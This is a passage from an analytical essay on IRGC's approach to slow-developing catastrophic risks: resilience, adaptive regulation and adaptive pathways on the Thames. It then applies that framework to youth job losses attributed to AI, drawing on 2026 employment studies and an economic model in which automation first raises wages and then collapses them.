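Critics of resilience object that it shifts the burden of dealing with a risk from those who cause it to those exposed to it. If governments had responded to ozone loss with resilience alone, CFC makers could have carried on producing the chemicals while everyone else bought sun cream and farmers looked for crops that could tolerate more ultraviolet light. This would have been unjust even if it had cost less in total than replacing CFCs.

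The second volume of IRGC's guide has some evidence on a related problem. After Katrina, the federal government needed sites for trailers to house people who had lost their homes. Daniel Aldrich and his co-authors describe how well-connected neighbourhoods used their influence to keep the trailers out, which slowed recovery elsewhere in the city. The example shows that one community's resilience can come at another's expense, though it is not quite the critics' complaint, because these neighbourhoods had not caused the hurricane. In the same volume, Baum also raised the problem of moral hazard. People who expect to recover easily may take greater risks, and so may a company that expects others to cope with the results.

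IRGC replies that resilience complements prevention and does not replace it. The 2018 guidelines state that risk analysis and resilience analysis "must be considered complementary", and recommend prevention, adaptation and preparation for crises as strategies that organisations can combine. The 2013 proposal also left room for "preventative and palliative measures". These passages show that IRGC does not want to abandon prevention, though they are in some tension with the phrase "best and often only way".

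The reply does not settle who should pay. Two measures can complement each other in principle and still compete for the same budget, and a polluter usually pays less for the one that somebody else carries out. Governments could address this by making those who create a risk pay to protect those exposed to it. IRGC's advice on resilience is compatible with such a charge but does not require one.

### A narrower argument

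The argument still supports building resilience alongside prevention. Many complex systems can undergo critical transitions, and some of these will happen despite every effort to foresee or stop them. A society that has prepared only for prevention will then have nothing to fall back on. IRGC came close to this position in 2016, when the first volume of its guide described resilience strategies as necessary where impacts are uncertain and consequences may be catastrophic.

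The right balance between resilience and prevention depends on the hazard. Resilience deserves most of the effort when nobody can remove the cause (as with hurricanes), when the danger is still unknown, or when the transition is already under way. Prevention should come first when people know the source and can control it, especially if the loss would be permanent. For many slow hazards, people know the source but could control it only at great cost and over decades. In those cases, resilience can limit the damage while work to remove the cause continues, provided that the people responsible for the cause do not treat resilience as a reason to stop that work.

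## The step-by-step procedure and adaptive regulation

People have to decide case by case whether a hazard calls for prevention, resilience or both, and the answer may change as evidence comes in. IRGC offered two procedures for doing this, one in 2013 for governments and one in 2018 mainly for organisations. It also promoted planned adaptive regulation, in which regulators decide from the start how they will learn from a rule and revise it.

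### The 2013 procedure

According to IRGC, Fisher's 2013 concept note ended with the outline of a framework that governments could use. This outline appears to be the policy proposal that lists four features of slow-developing catastrophic risks. The proposal adapts IRGC's general method of risk governance to these risks.

Officials begin by scanning for early signs of change and building scenarios of "alternative worlds". They consider what is driving change in resources, the environment, population and geopolitics. They look for opportunities as well as dangers, partly to give politicians a reason to use the evidence.

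Next, they choose a specific risk and describe its type, its main components, its timescale, and who would suffer or benefit from a critical transition. They also set the system's boundaries, which can determine the diagnosis. If they draw the boundary at the Aral Sea's shoreline, the system is a lake that would refill if its rivers returned, while a wider boundary also includes the farms that keep the rivers from reaching it.

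The third step is to assess the system's present state and how it may develop. Officials use models, along with social and historical knowledge, and list the warnings that would suggest a critical transition is near. They then weigh the risk against other problems and decide whether to prevent the transition, soften its effects or do nothing for now. If they decide to act, they use the listed warnings to help choose when. Relying on these warnings is a weak point, since they often come too late for slow measures. The fifth step is to develop options for managing the risk, with science as the basis for regulation.

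In this order, officials decide whether to act before they have developed the options. But the case for waiting depends on what prevention would cost, which they can hardly know until they have worked out what they would do. In practice they would have to go back and forth between the decision and the options. The 2018 procedure makes more sense because it puts the decision after the options.

According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2013* (2014), the Zurich workshop of June 2013 ended with two questions for further research: which quantitative models could represent how these risks develop, and what kinds of institution could work well with such models while staying flexible. The 2018 guidelines addressed the second question by describing what a single organisation could do.

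### The seven steps of 2018

| Step | What the organisation does | What it should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explore the system | Studies its own workings, its surroundings and its links with others | A description of the system, its boundaries and the direction in which it is heading |
| 2. Develop scenarios | Imagines several futures, including unlikely ones | Accounts of how the system may change and what would threaten the organisation |
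| 3. Set goals | Has its board decide what to aim for and how much risk and uncertainty to accept | Objectives for the short, medium and long term |
| 4. Develop strategies | Works with others in the system on ways to deal with each scenario | A list of strategies, with specific measures for resilience |
| 5. Address unexpected barriers and sudden shifts | Looks for obstacles such as poor incentives or withheld information, and prepares for shocks | A way past the obstacles that could block its long-term goals |
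| 6. Decide, test and implement | Compares the options, tries them out, and assigns money and responsibility | A final decision and a strategy in operation |
| 7. Monitor, learn and adapt | Collects data and reviews the strategy at regular intervals | An updated strategy and a greater capacity to adapt |

The scenarios resemble the stress tests that regulators set for banks. IRGC asks organisations to estimate how well they would cope with each future, not how likely it is. Organisations can also start from a future they want and work backwards to the actions that would lead there. Leaving out likelihood suits risks whose probability nobody can calculate, but in Step 3 the board still has to judge which scenarios deserve money, and that requires at least a rough idea of how likely they are.

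IRGC partly avoids the problem by recommending robust decisions, which give acceptable results in several futures instead of the best result in one. Suppose one strategy would earn a company 10 million dollars if a fishery survives and lose it 8 million if the fishery collapses, while another would earn 4 million if it survives and 3 million if it collapses. The second strategy is robust. It also has the higher expected return if the fishery's chance of surviving is below about 65 per cent, so board members who put that chance at 20 and 60 per cent can agree on it.

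Organisations can take the steps in a different order or repeat them. IRGC advises starting with Step 5 in an emergency. A fishing company whose nets suddenly come up empty cannot spend a year writing scenarios, so it deals with the crisis before returning to the earlier steps.

IRGC also recommends testing a strategy on a small scale before adopting it widely. Its example is US health insurance, where Massachusetts and other states experimented with insurance exchanges before Congress passed the Affordable Care Act. Where mistakes would be very expensive or irreversible, it suggests simulation instead. In a system with a tipping point, a small trial may put too little pressure on the system to reach that point. The trial will then go well, but no one will learn from it what happens at higher pressure.

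### The navigator

A process manager coordinates the seven steps. IRGC says an organisation that is deliberately changing itself or its surroundings may also need a "navigator", who helps it develop new abilities rather than apply existing procedures. In a small organisation, one person can do both jobs.

The work is largely getting people to cooperate. The process manager brings together specialists from different fields, explains scientific findings in terms decision-makers can use, and checks that the methods are sound. The navigator finds outside experts, builds trust in the people in charge, and makes sure someone in the organisation is responsible for each systemic risk. IRGC compares the role to that of transition teams in American politics, which prepare newly elected politicians before they take office.

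The role is named after a ship's navigator, who tracks the ship's position and advises the captain but does not take command. Likewise, IRGC's navigator cannot decide how an organisation should balance its short-term and long-term goals. IRGC acknowledges that leaders may invest too little in guarding against future dangers, perhaps because they expect to leave before the dangers arrive.

A navigator could therefore help an organisation that has failed to notice or understand a warning, but can do little for one that understands the warning and still prefers to wait. In Newfoundland in 1989, another adviser would probably have changed nothing, because the fisheries minister already had the scientists' advice and the power to follow it.

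### From governments to organisations

Under the 2013 proposal, officials find out who would suffer and who would benefit if a transition occurred. Under the 2018 procedure, an organisation's board asks what threatens the organisation and how much risk it is willing to accept. This change matters most when an organisation can escape a harm that others cannot.

Suppose a cannery on a shrinking lake follows all seven steps and decides to buy its fish elsewhere. The procedure has worked, because the cannery will survive, but the lake is still shrinking and the local fishing crews have lost their main customer. IRGC encourages organisations to work with others and says the losers from a transition need support, but none of the seven steps requires anyone to provide it.

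IRGC wrote its guidelines for organisations because it wanted them to be adaptable to each organisation's needs, and because it thought a company in which few people can block a decision may act more easily than a democracy that has to deliberate first. Public bodies can use the guidelines too, and a government, unlike a company, has the authority to limit everyone's water use.

### Planned adaptive regulation

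IRGC mainly advised governments that do use this authority to adopt planned adaptive regulation. Morgan and colleagues define it as designing each rule from the start so that regulators collect data, learn from experience and revise the rule over time. Regulators normally know least about a rule's effects on the day they adopt it, yet many rules stay the same until something goes wrong.

Regulators first record a baseline of conditions before the rule takes effect, so they can later tell what it has changed. They then collect data on its effects and fund research into questions they could not answer at the outset. They also set a date for a review, or a measured result that would trigger one immediately. After the review, they keep, tighten, relax or repeal the rule.

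American limits on air pollution, one of IRGC's examples, show how this works. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each limit at least every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. In 1997 the EPA set its first limit on fine particles, which can get deep into the lungs, at a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. The evidence came largely from two studies linking the particles to early deaths, and industry groups disputed it.

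Few places measured fine particles at the time, so the EPA and the states built a national network of monitors, which gave them a baseline. Congress paid for more research and asked the National Research Council to advise on priorities. An independent institute reanalysed the data from the two disputed studies and broadly confirmed their results in 2000.

The EPA kept the yearly limit at 15 in 2006, lowered it to 12 in 2012, kept it there in 2020 and lowered it to 9 in 2024. The rule became stricter as the evidence grew, but not smoothly. The first three reviews took about nine, six and eight years instead of five. A legal duty to review the evidence also does not ensure that officials will follow it. In 2006 the EPA rejected its scientific committee's advice to lower the yearly limit, and a court sent the decision back in 2009. In November 2025, after a change of president, the EPA asked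 a court to strike down the limit of 9.

Morgan and colleagues mention two drawbacks of adaptive rules, the expense of collecting data and the instability of policy. A power company that installs a filter meant to last 30 years, for example, wants to know that the filter will still comply with the law in ten years. Morgan and colleagues conclude that the best interval between reviews varies from case to case.

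A simple model shows why. Suppose each review costs *R*, and the yearly harm from an outdated rule grows by *g* for every year since the last review. With *T* years between reviews, the average cost per year is

*R*/*T* + *g* × *T*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*g*). If a review costs 20 million dollars and *g* is 1.6 million, the best interval is five years. If each revision also costs industry 60 million dollars in new equipment, *R* rises to 80 million and the best interval to ten years. But if knowledge or technology then starts changing four times as fast, so that *g* is 6.4 million, the best interval is five years again. Frequent reviews are therefore most useful in fast-changing fields where adjustment is cheap.

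Drug regulators can revise an approval when the evidence warrants it, rather than on a fixed schedule. In adaptive licensing, they first allow a drug for a limited group of patients who need it, monitor the results, and then decide whether to allow it for others. Later patients benefit from what doctors learn by treating the early ones, who run a greater risk. Morgan and colleagues report that the United States and the EU have both been moving toward this approach.

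A 2016 IRGC report that they quote applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. It suggests that regulators might allow the cars on the road before they are quite as safe as human drivers, because early use would speed up improvement and reduce accidents overall. This is harder to justify than early access to a drug, because the patient has a serious need and can refuse the treatment, while a pedestrian has not agreed to take part.

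Slow-developing catastrophic risks are especially hard for all such schemes to handle, because a system with a tipping point may show little harm until shortly before it collapses. Regulators who measure only the harm so far would keep renewing a rule that is too weak. They also need to measure the pressure on the system, such as the amount of water taken from a river, and to set their trigger for action well below the level they believe is dangerous.

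### Five conditions for governing global risks

In 2022, Fisher and Sandberg considered what institutions would be suitable for governing threats to humanity. They argued that most proposals for governing global catastrophic risks start with a favoured form of government and apply it to the world. They tried instead to start with how complex adaptive systems behave and work out what governing them requires. They identified five conditions that they consider necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

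The first condition is that those in charge recognize they usually cannot have certainty or full control. Politicians have an incentive to claim more control than they have, and they lose trust when events prove them wrong.

Flexibility and speed are necessary because complex systems can change abruptly. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby held that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system has ways of behaving, a requirement no regulator of the world economy could meet. Fisher and Sandberg think simpler rules may be enough. For example, rice farmers in Bali have coped with centuries of political upheaval by copying their most successful neighbours.

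The condition of integrated monitoring and action requires that the people who monitor a system be able to act on what they find. They also have to choose what they measure carefully, because a measure can stop being informative once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). For example, if a ministry rewards fishing ports for reporting larger fish, crews may throw the small ones back dead, and the reported sizes will rise while the stock declines.

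Most of the other conditions require cooperation and coordination, but international action tends to go only as far as the least willing party allows. Finally, resilience and preparedness require spending before a crisis, and Fisher and Sandberg suspect that persuading those in power to spend the money may be the hardest problem.

Fisher and Sandberg then compared 14 proposed approaches with these conditions and found that three met all five. The first, from research on supply chains, is meant to balance central control with letting order emerge from the actions of many firms. The second, adaptive policies for deep uncertainty, involves preparing to change a policy if the situation gets worse. The third, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, extends such policies into a long-term plan with several possible routes. Fisher and Sandberg consider adaptive policies the most promising approach.

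Two approaches, resilience thinking and sensitive intervention points, came close. Resilience thinking does not clearly require cooperation. Sensitive intervention points are places or moments where feedback amplifies a small action into a large effect, but leaders could use them while still believing in top-down control and without preparing for failure.

The comparison is useful for finding gaps in a proposal, but it is weak evidence that a proposal would work. The scores are judgements of what each approach involves on paper, and they are not always consistent. The table credits sensitive intervention points with recognition and preparedness, although according to the text the approach strictly requires neither. The comparison also did not test whether governments that met more of the conditions handled real crises better.

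The claim that all five conditions are necessary is harder to defend. Fisher and Sandberg know of no existing system of governance that meets them and conclude that the world needs a totally new approach. But governments have dealt quite successfully with ozone-damaging chemicals through an ordinary treaty, the Montreal Protocol. It provides for scientific assessments at least every four years and lets members speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. Either the protocol meets the five conditions, so an existing arrangement can meet them, or at least one of the conditions was not necessary for dealing with a global risk.

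Adriana Abdenur, an adviser to the United Nations, argues that strengthening existing global institutions is the most effective and legitimate way to deal with poorly understood risks. Fisher and Sandberg call that approach ill-conceived and dangerous. The ozone treaty supports Abdenur's view, at least for a risk with a few known sources. Fisher and Sandberg's objection is stronger for risks that spread too fast for treaty negotiations, such as pandemics.

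### Reflexivity

Fisher and Sandberg also stress that those who govern a system are part of it. They call this reflexivity, a term they take from the investor George Soros and the economist Eric Beinhocker. A government's actions change how people behave, and their response can change both what the government believes and what it can do next. A thermostat also responds to the temperature it changes, but it always follows the same rule.

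Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some authorities spoke with too much confidence, and people later took their mistakes as proof of ignorance. Mistrust made some people reluctant to wear masks or accept vaccines, which raised infection rates. Governments responded with stricter measures, which set off protests. Planners who assumed the public's behavior would not change would have missed these effects.

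Fisher and Sandberg argue that reflexivity does not make planning impossible. One could object that a government would have to predict how people will respond to its plan, then how they will respond to a plan that anticipates their response, and so on without end. They reply that engineers already build control systems that take account of their own predictions, and that these work because they aim for a good result rather than a perfect one.

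The reply shows that the endless chain need not stop anyone from acting. But people, unlike a chemical plant, often study what controls them and look for ways around it. Companies subject to an adaptive rule know which data will decide its next revision, so they have a reason to influence those data. For example, a drug maker with a provisional licence may be slow to finish a study that could end its sales. Regulators can reduce this problem by having independent bodies collect the data, which is probably why IRGC wanted research with credible oversight.

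### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues described dynamic adaptive policy pathways in 2013 as a way to plan when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Planners describe the present situation, their goals and the main uncertainties, and use scenarios to find out when current arrangements would no longer be good enough. They list possible actions and estimate a "sell-by date" for each, the point at which it would no longer meet the goals. They then map possible sequences of actions, choose a preferred route, and set triggers for switching. After that they carry out the first actions and monitor conditions.

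The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames Estuary uses similar reasoning, although work on it began earlier. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London, has protected the city from storm surges since 1982. The gates have to close more often as the sea rises, and engineers want to close them no more than about 50 times a year to leave time for maintenance. Closures reached that number in the stormy winter of 2013–14.

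The agency's 2012 plan assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but included options for up to 2.7 metres, because the agency wanted neither to build for the worst forecast at once nor to count on a slow rise. Under the plan, it first raises walls and maintains the present barrier, and could build a new barrier later. The agency tracks ten indicators, such as sea level and the condition of the defences, and carries out a full review every ten years. After the first review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It plans to choose a long-term replacement or upgrade for the barrier by 2040 and to have it working by 2070.

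A sell-by date alone is not enough when 30 years pass between choosing a replacement and finishing it. Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, the barrier will last 100 years, and planners must decide on its replacement after 70, when the rise has reached 42 centimetres. If the sea rises twice as fast, the barrier will last only 50 years, and they must decide after 20, at 24 centimetres. Planners who still waited for 42 centimetres would have only 15 years left to do 30 years' work. They therefore have to monitor how fast the sea is rising as well as how far it has risen.

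Keeping several routes open also has a drawback, because the authorities have to reserve land for defences they may never build, and nobody can put houses on it in the meantime. This is usually cheaper than building a huge barrier too early, but local people may disagree.

The Thames is a favourable case for adaptive planning because one agency leads the work, the sea level is easy to measure, and engineers know fairly well how high the water must be to overtop a wall. A planner dealing with a fishery or an economy may not know where the tipping point is, or whether there is one, and so cannot reliably estimate when current policy will stop working. Sea-level rise is also too visible to count as a slow-developing catastrophic risk, so the best-developed example of an adaptive plan addresses an easier problem than the one IRGC set out to solve.

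### IRGC's influence

Morgan and colleagues, several of whom led IRGC, believe it influenced policy mainly through international bodies such as the OECD and the EU, which adapted its advice to their own needs. A former OECD director called IRGC "the scout before the caravan". Morgan and colleagues also admit that it has been difficult to get beyond anecdotes and measure this influence.

The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* starts with horizon scanning and continues with scenarios, as both of IRGC's procedures do, but IRGC's influence is hard to establish because these techniques are much older than IRGC. The oil company Shell made scenario planning well known in the 1970s, and its planners helped IRGC run a workshop in March 2013. Both organisations may have drawn on the same tradition. IRGC also cited OECD recommendations throughout its 2018 guidelines, so ideas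 evidently passed in both directions.

IRGC compared American and European regulation in a 2017 report, recommended planned adaptive regulation to both sides, and briefed the European Parliament. Morgan and colleagues do not identify a law that changed as a result. Members of an IRGC advisory group also worked with the European Medicines Agency on adaptive licensing. IRGC then drew on that experience in its advice on synthetic biology, and here too it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

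IRGC has a more specific connection with China, where it launched a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2013. The launch took place at a conference organised with the science ministry and an advisory office of the State Council, China's cabinet. Liu Yanhua, a vice-minister of science who sat on IRGC's board, later chaired the country's expert committee on climate change and used IRGC's approach to examine climate risks. Chinese researchers have also applied the general framework to subjects from food safety to campus bullying. These examples show that people used IRGC's ideas, but don't establish that doing so improved their decisions.

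Nearly all of this evidence concerns IRGC's general framework for risk governance, not its procedures for slow-developing or systemic risks. Morgan and colleagues write that organisations and governments drew on resilience concepts during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that IRGC's earlier work had provided foundations for this. But many other people had written about resilience by then, and they name no government that followed the seven steps.

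IRGC also had no power to make anyone start the procedure. Its 2018 guidelines depend on strong leadership and a willingness to consider the long term, which are often missing where institutions neglect a slow hazard. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, citizens and states can sue if the EPA misses a five-year review deadline, and courts have repeatedly ordered the agency to finish by a fixed date. A legislature could likewise require a ministry to carry out the scanning and assessment in IRGC's procedure and publish the results, but someone would first have to persuade legislators that a slow hazard deserves a law.

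## Testing the framework on job losses caused by AI

IRGC's definition of slow-developing catastrophic risks is general enough to apply to job losses caused by AI, although IRGC did not have AI and employment in mind when it wrote its reports and its remit excluded mainly economic risks. Such job losses would qualify if the people who have to act on them do not notice them growing, and if they could push the labour market through a critical transition with catastrophic losses. The employment studies of 2026 mostly help to assess the first condition. Assessing the second depends on economic models and on evidence of what happened to workers in earlier upheavals.

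### Fewer young people hired

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, a rating of how far language models could take over or speed up the work.

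Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 per cent. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025.

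Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 10 per cent among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, and by about 6 per cent in the whole sample. Because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, their losses barely affect the total.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers' departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Employers can shrink an occupation considerably by hiring less. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5 per cent of the original workforce retires each year, so an employer that stops hiring can halve its staff in 20 years without dismissing anyone. The lost jobs would not appear in layoff statistics. The people who would once have got them would be working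 elsewhere, studying or looking for work, and few could say which job they had missed.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published in October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do the work or help with it. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring for office jobs. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment was not significantly different between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

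Statistics Canada, by contrast, used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, as CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate among people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, the hiring rate should have fallen more in the second group.

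### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors counted how many young people held jobs exposed to AI, while Statistics Canada measured how quickly employers were hiring. The Canadian age group also starts at 15, so it includes many teenagers in shops and restaurants, where AI does little of the work and hiring was weak for other reasons.

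The size of the gap also depends on the data used. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and exposed occupations are over-represented among their staff. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a national household survey for 2022 to 2024, young people's employment had grown 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13.2 points less in the ADP sample over the same period. The survey estimate's margin of error ran from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so there may have been no gap. Household surveys represent the country better but include few young people in exposed occupations, so they can miss a real change in that group's employment.

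It is also hard to separate AI's effect from everything else that happened after 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called an earlier version of the American diagnosis flawed, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors credit them with raising one rival explanation, the sharp rise in interest rates that began months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths almost unchanged, at about 18 percentage points. But that adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

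Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes more difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9. Whether this adjustment is right depends on why graduates are struggling. If the reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education hides some of AI's effect. But if the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' schooling, the adjustment removes an effect that AI didn't cause.

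The choice of starting date also affects the result. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their relative position has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed that early gain. The remaining 17 came after November 2022, when exposed jobs were already back to their usual position. A return to normal doesn't explain this further fall, which is evidence that there was another cause, though not that the cause was AI. Canadian coding jobs had a similar boom, with a hiring rate that exceeded 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021 before falling to 1.9 per cent. Tahsin Mehdi of Statistics Canada thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

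Evidence from other countries is inconclusive. In 2025, 35 per cent of Norwegian workers used generative AI, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15 per cent. Yet Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young people especially vulnerable. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their* (2026) attributes the general decline in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but describes young people losing ground in AI-related fields while older workers gain. The Bank of Canada found that, since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had come to have more trouble finding work relative to others, though some of the change came before ChatGPT.

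Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work with it. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 per cent for each standard step towards handing tasks over. The fall was about 4 per cent for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Working with the model had no such association with falling employment. Rival explanations, such as high interest rates or remote work, do not easily account for this pattern. On balance, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for some office jobs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

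Job losses caused by AI fit IRGC's condition on visibility poorly. Economists publish new figures every few months, and 62 per cent of French people think AI puts jobs at risk, according to the French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). But people cannot see how much of the change AI has caused. That can delay action just as effectively as a risk they cannot see, because a minister who doubts the cause can wait for the next study.

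### Wages that rise and then collapse

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives the best-known economic account of how a sudden break could come. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. The paper models work as a collection of tasks of varying complexity. As computing advances, machines can do more complex tasks, but making any product requires some of every task.

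Because the tasks depend on one another, automation at first raises wages. A builder with a machine that lays bricks can finish more houses, and the tasks that still need a person, such as wiring, now limit output. People who can do them earn more. But as machines take over more of the tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain, and their pay falls. Once machines can do everything, no one will pay a worker more than a machine would cost for the same work.

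A simplified version with a fixed stock of machines shows the pattern. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the number of machines per worker, with each machine as productive as one person at the tasks it can do. If tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another, output per worker is

*Y* = 1 / [(1 − *a*)² + *a*²/*K*],

and the wage is (1 − *a*)² × *Y*² for as long as it stays above 1, which is what a worker earns by competing directly with a machine. The table uses 100 machines per worker.

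| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 80% | 21.6 | 18.6 | 86% |
| 90% | 55.2 | 30.5 | 55% |
| 95% | 86.8 | 18.8 | 22% |
| 98% | 100.0 | 4.0 | 4% |
| 100% | 101.0 | 1.0 | 1% |

For most of the process, each advance in automation raises wages. Workers who judged the technology by their wages would welcome it until machines could do nine-tenths of the tasks, and then, as machines took over the last tenth, lose nearly everything they had gained. This fits IRGC's point that trial and error misleads people when results stay good until shortly before a collapse.

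The result depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. With 10,000 machines per worker instead of 100, wages peak when 99 per cent of tasks are automated, because the remaining human tasks hold back much more production. Korinek and Suh let the stock of machines grow over time and simulated full automation after 20 years and after five. They also found that wages can keep rising forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. The collapse therefore depends on the assumption that the complexity of human work has a limit and that machines will reach it.

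In later work, *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale University modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In this model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero. Workers would not necessarily become poorer than they are today, because a tiny share of an enormous income can still be a decent wage.

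Neither model describes a critical transition in IRGC's sense. In the table, each level of automation has only one wage, so if automation fell from 98 back to 90 per cent, the wage would return to 30.5. After a critical transition, the system stays in its new state when the pressure eases, like the ball in the second hollow. To model one, economists would have to add some feedback that keeps wages or employment low after the original cause has weakened. The absence of a second stable state may be little comfort to workers, though, because the fall in wages is steep and the automation is unlikely to be reversed.

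### Whether a labour market can tip

Labour markets have absorbed very large changes before. About 40 per cent of American workers were on farms in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000, yet the country did not end the century with mass unemployment. This was damping feedback, because falling food prices left people with money for other things, and other industries hired the workers who would once have farmed. The French Treasury describes the same opposing forces for AI, which can replace some workers but also make firms more productive and so increase their demand for labour. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect on employment.

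James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross examined a closer parallel in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network, eliminating most of those jobs city by city. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were just as likely to find work, mainly in offices, restaurants and other services. But ten years after losing their jobs, the former operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

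So far AI seems to be doing the reverse, sparing people who already have jobs and shutting out newcomers. If that continues, the experience of the next generation of telephone workers is encouraging, because young people can change occupations more easily than a 45-year-old can. But they can do so only if other occupations are open to them. AT&T's switches could only connect calls, whereas a language model that does a junior bookkeeper's work can also do much of the office work that the bookkeeper would turn to next.

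There is also evidence that job losses can sustain themselves. In 1986, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers used the word hysteresis to describe unemployment in Western Europe, which rose after the shocks of the 1970s and stayed high after they had passed. They suggested that people who still had jobs negotiated wages for themselves, with little regard for the unemployed, and that those out of work for years lost skills and contact with employers. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that competition from Chinese imports in the United States stopped growing around 2010, but employment in the hardest-hit places was still depressed in 2019. These cases are at least partial evidence of a second self-sustaining state, although neither involved a whole economy collapsing.

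The most plausible amplifying feedback comes from how staff are trained. Junior staff do routine work while they learn to do harder work. If firms give the routine work to AI and hire fewer juniors, there will be fewer experienced people in ten years, and employers will have more reason to automate senior jobs as well. A firm that kept training juniors would pay for the training and might then lose them to a competitor, which is the free-riding problem IRGC described. The opposing feedback is that a shortage of experienced staff would raise their pay and make training worthwhile again. In the ADP data, starting pay for older recruits has risen modestly faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs, but pay for people who stayed with their employer has risen more slowly. Nobody has shown which feedback is stronger, so a tipping point in the labour market remains a hypothesis.

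### How large the loss could be

The losses so far are far from catastrophic. Fisher and Sandberg's standard for a serious global risk was trillions of dollars. Even if AI caused the whole fall of 75,000 French contracts, each would have paid 30,000 euros a year, and none of the people affected found other work, the first year's loss would be 2.25 billion euros. The true figure is certainly much smaller.

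A collapse like the one in the table would easily reach that standard for workers. Americans earn roughly 15 trillion dollars a year in wages and benefits, so losing even a tenth would cost them 1.5 trillion annually. But in the model the economy as a whole loses nothing. Output per worker rises from 55 to 101 while the wage falls from 30.5 to 1, and the owners of the machines receive the difference. IRGC's definition requires economic losses but doesn't specify whose. If only the total counts, the ruin of nearly everyone who works for a living would not be an economic catastrophe, which seems to be a fault in the definition.

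Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs during the 1970s and 1980s. The men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after the layoff. If the longer-term effect lasted, a man who lost his job at 40 would live one to one and a half years less. Ten million workers affected similarly would lose at least ten million years of life in total, a large loss even for a catastrophe. The estimate may not apply to AI, though, because these men were established workers in a declining industrial region, and the people AI seems to be affecting now are at the start of their careers.

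Evidence about young people is more reassuring. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9 per cent less than other graduates, and that the difference faded within ten years. They recovered by moving to better employers as the economy improved. Young people shut out of work by AI may not get that chance, because there is no reason to expect automation to end after two years, as a recession might.

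### Institutions and the pace of change

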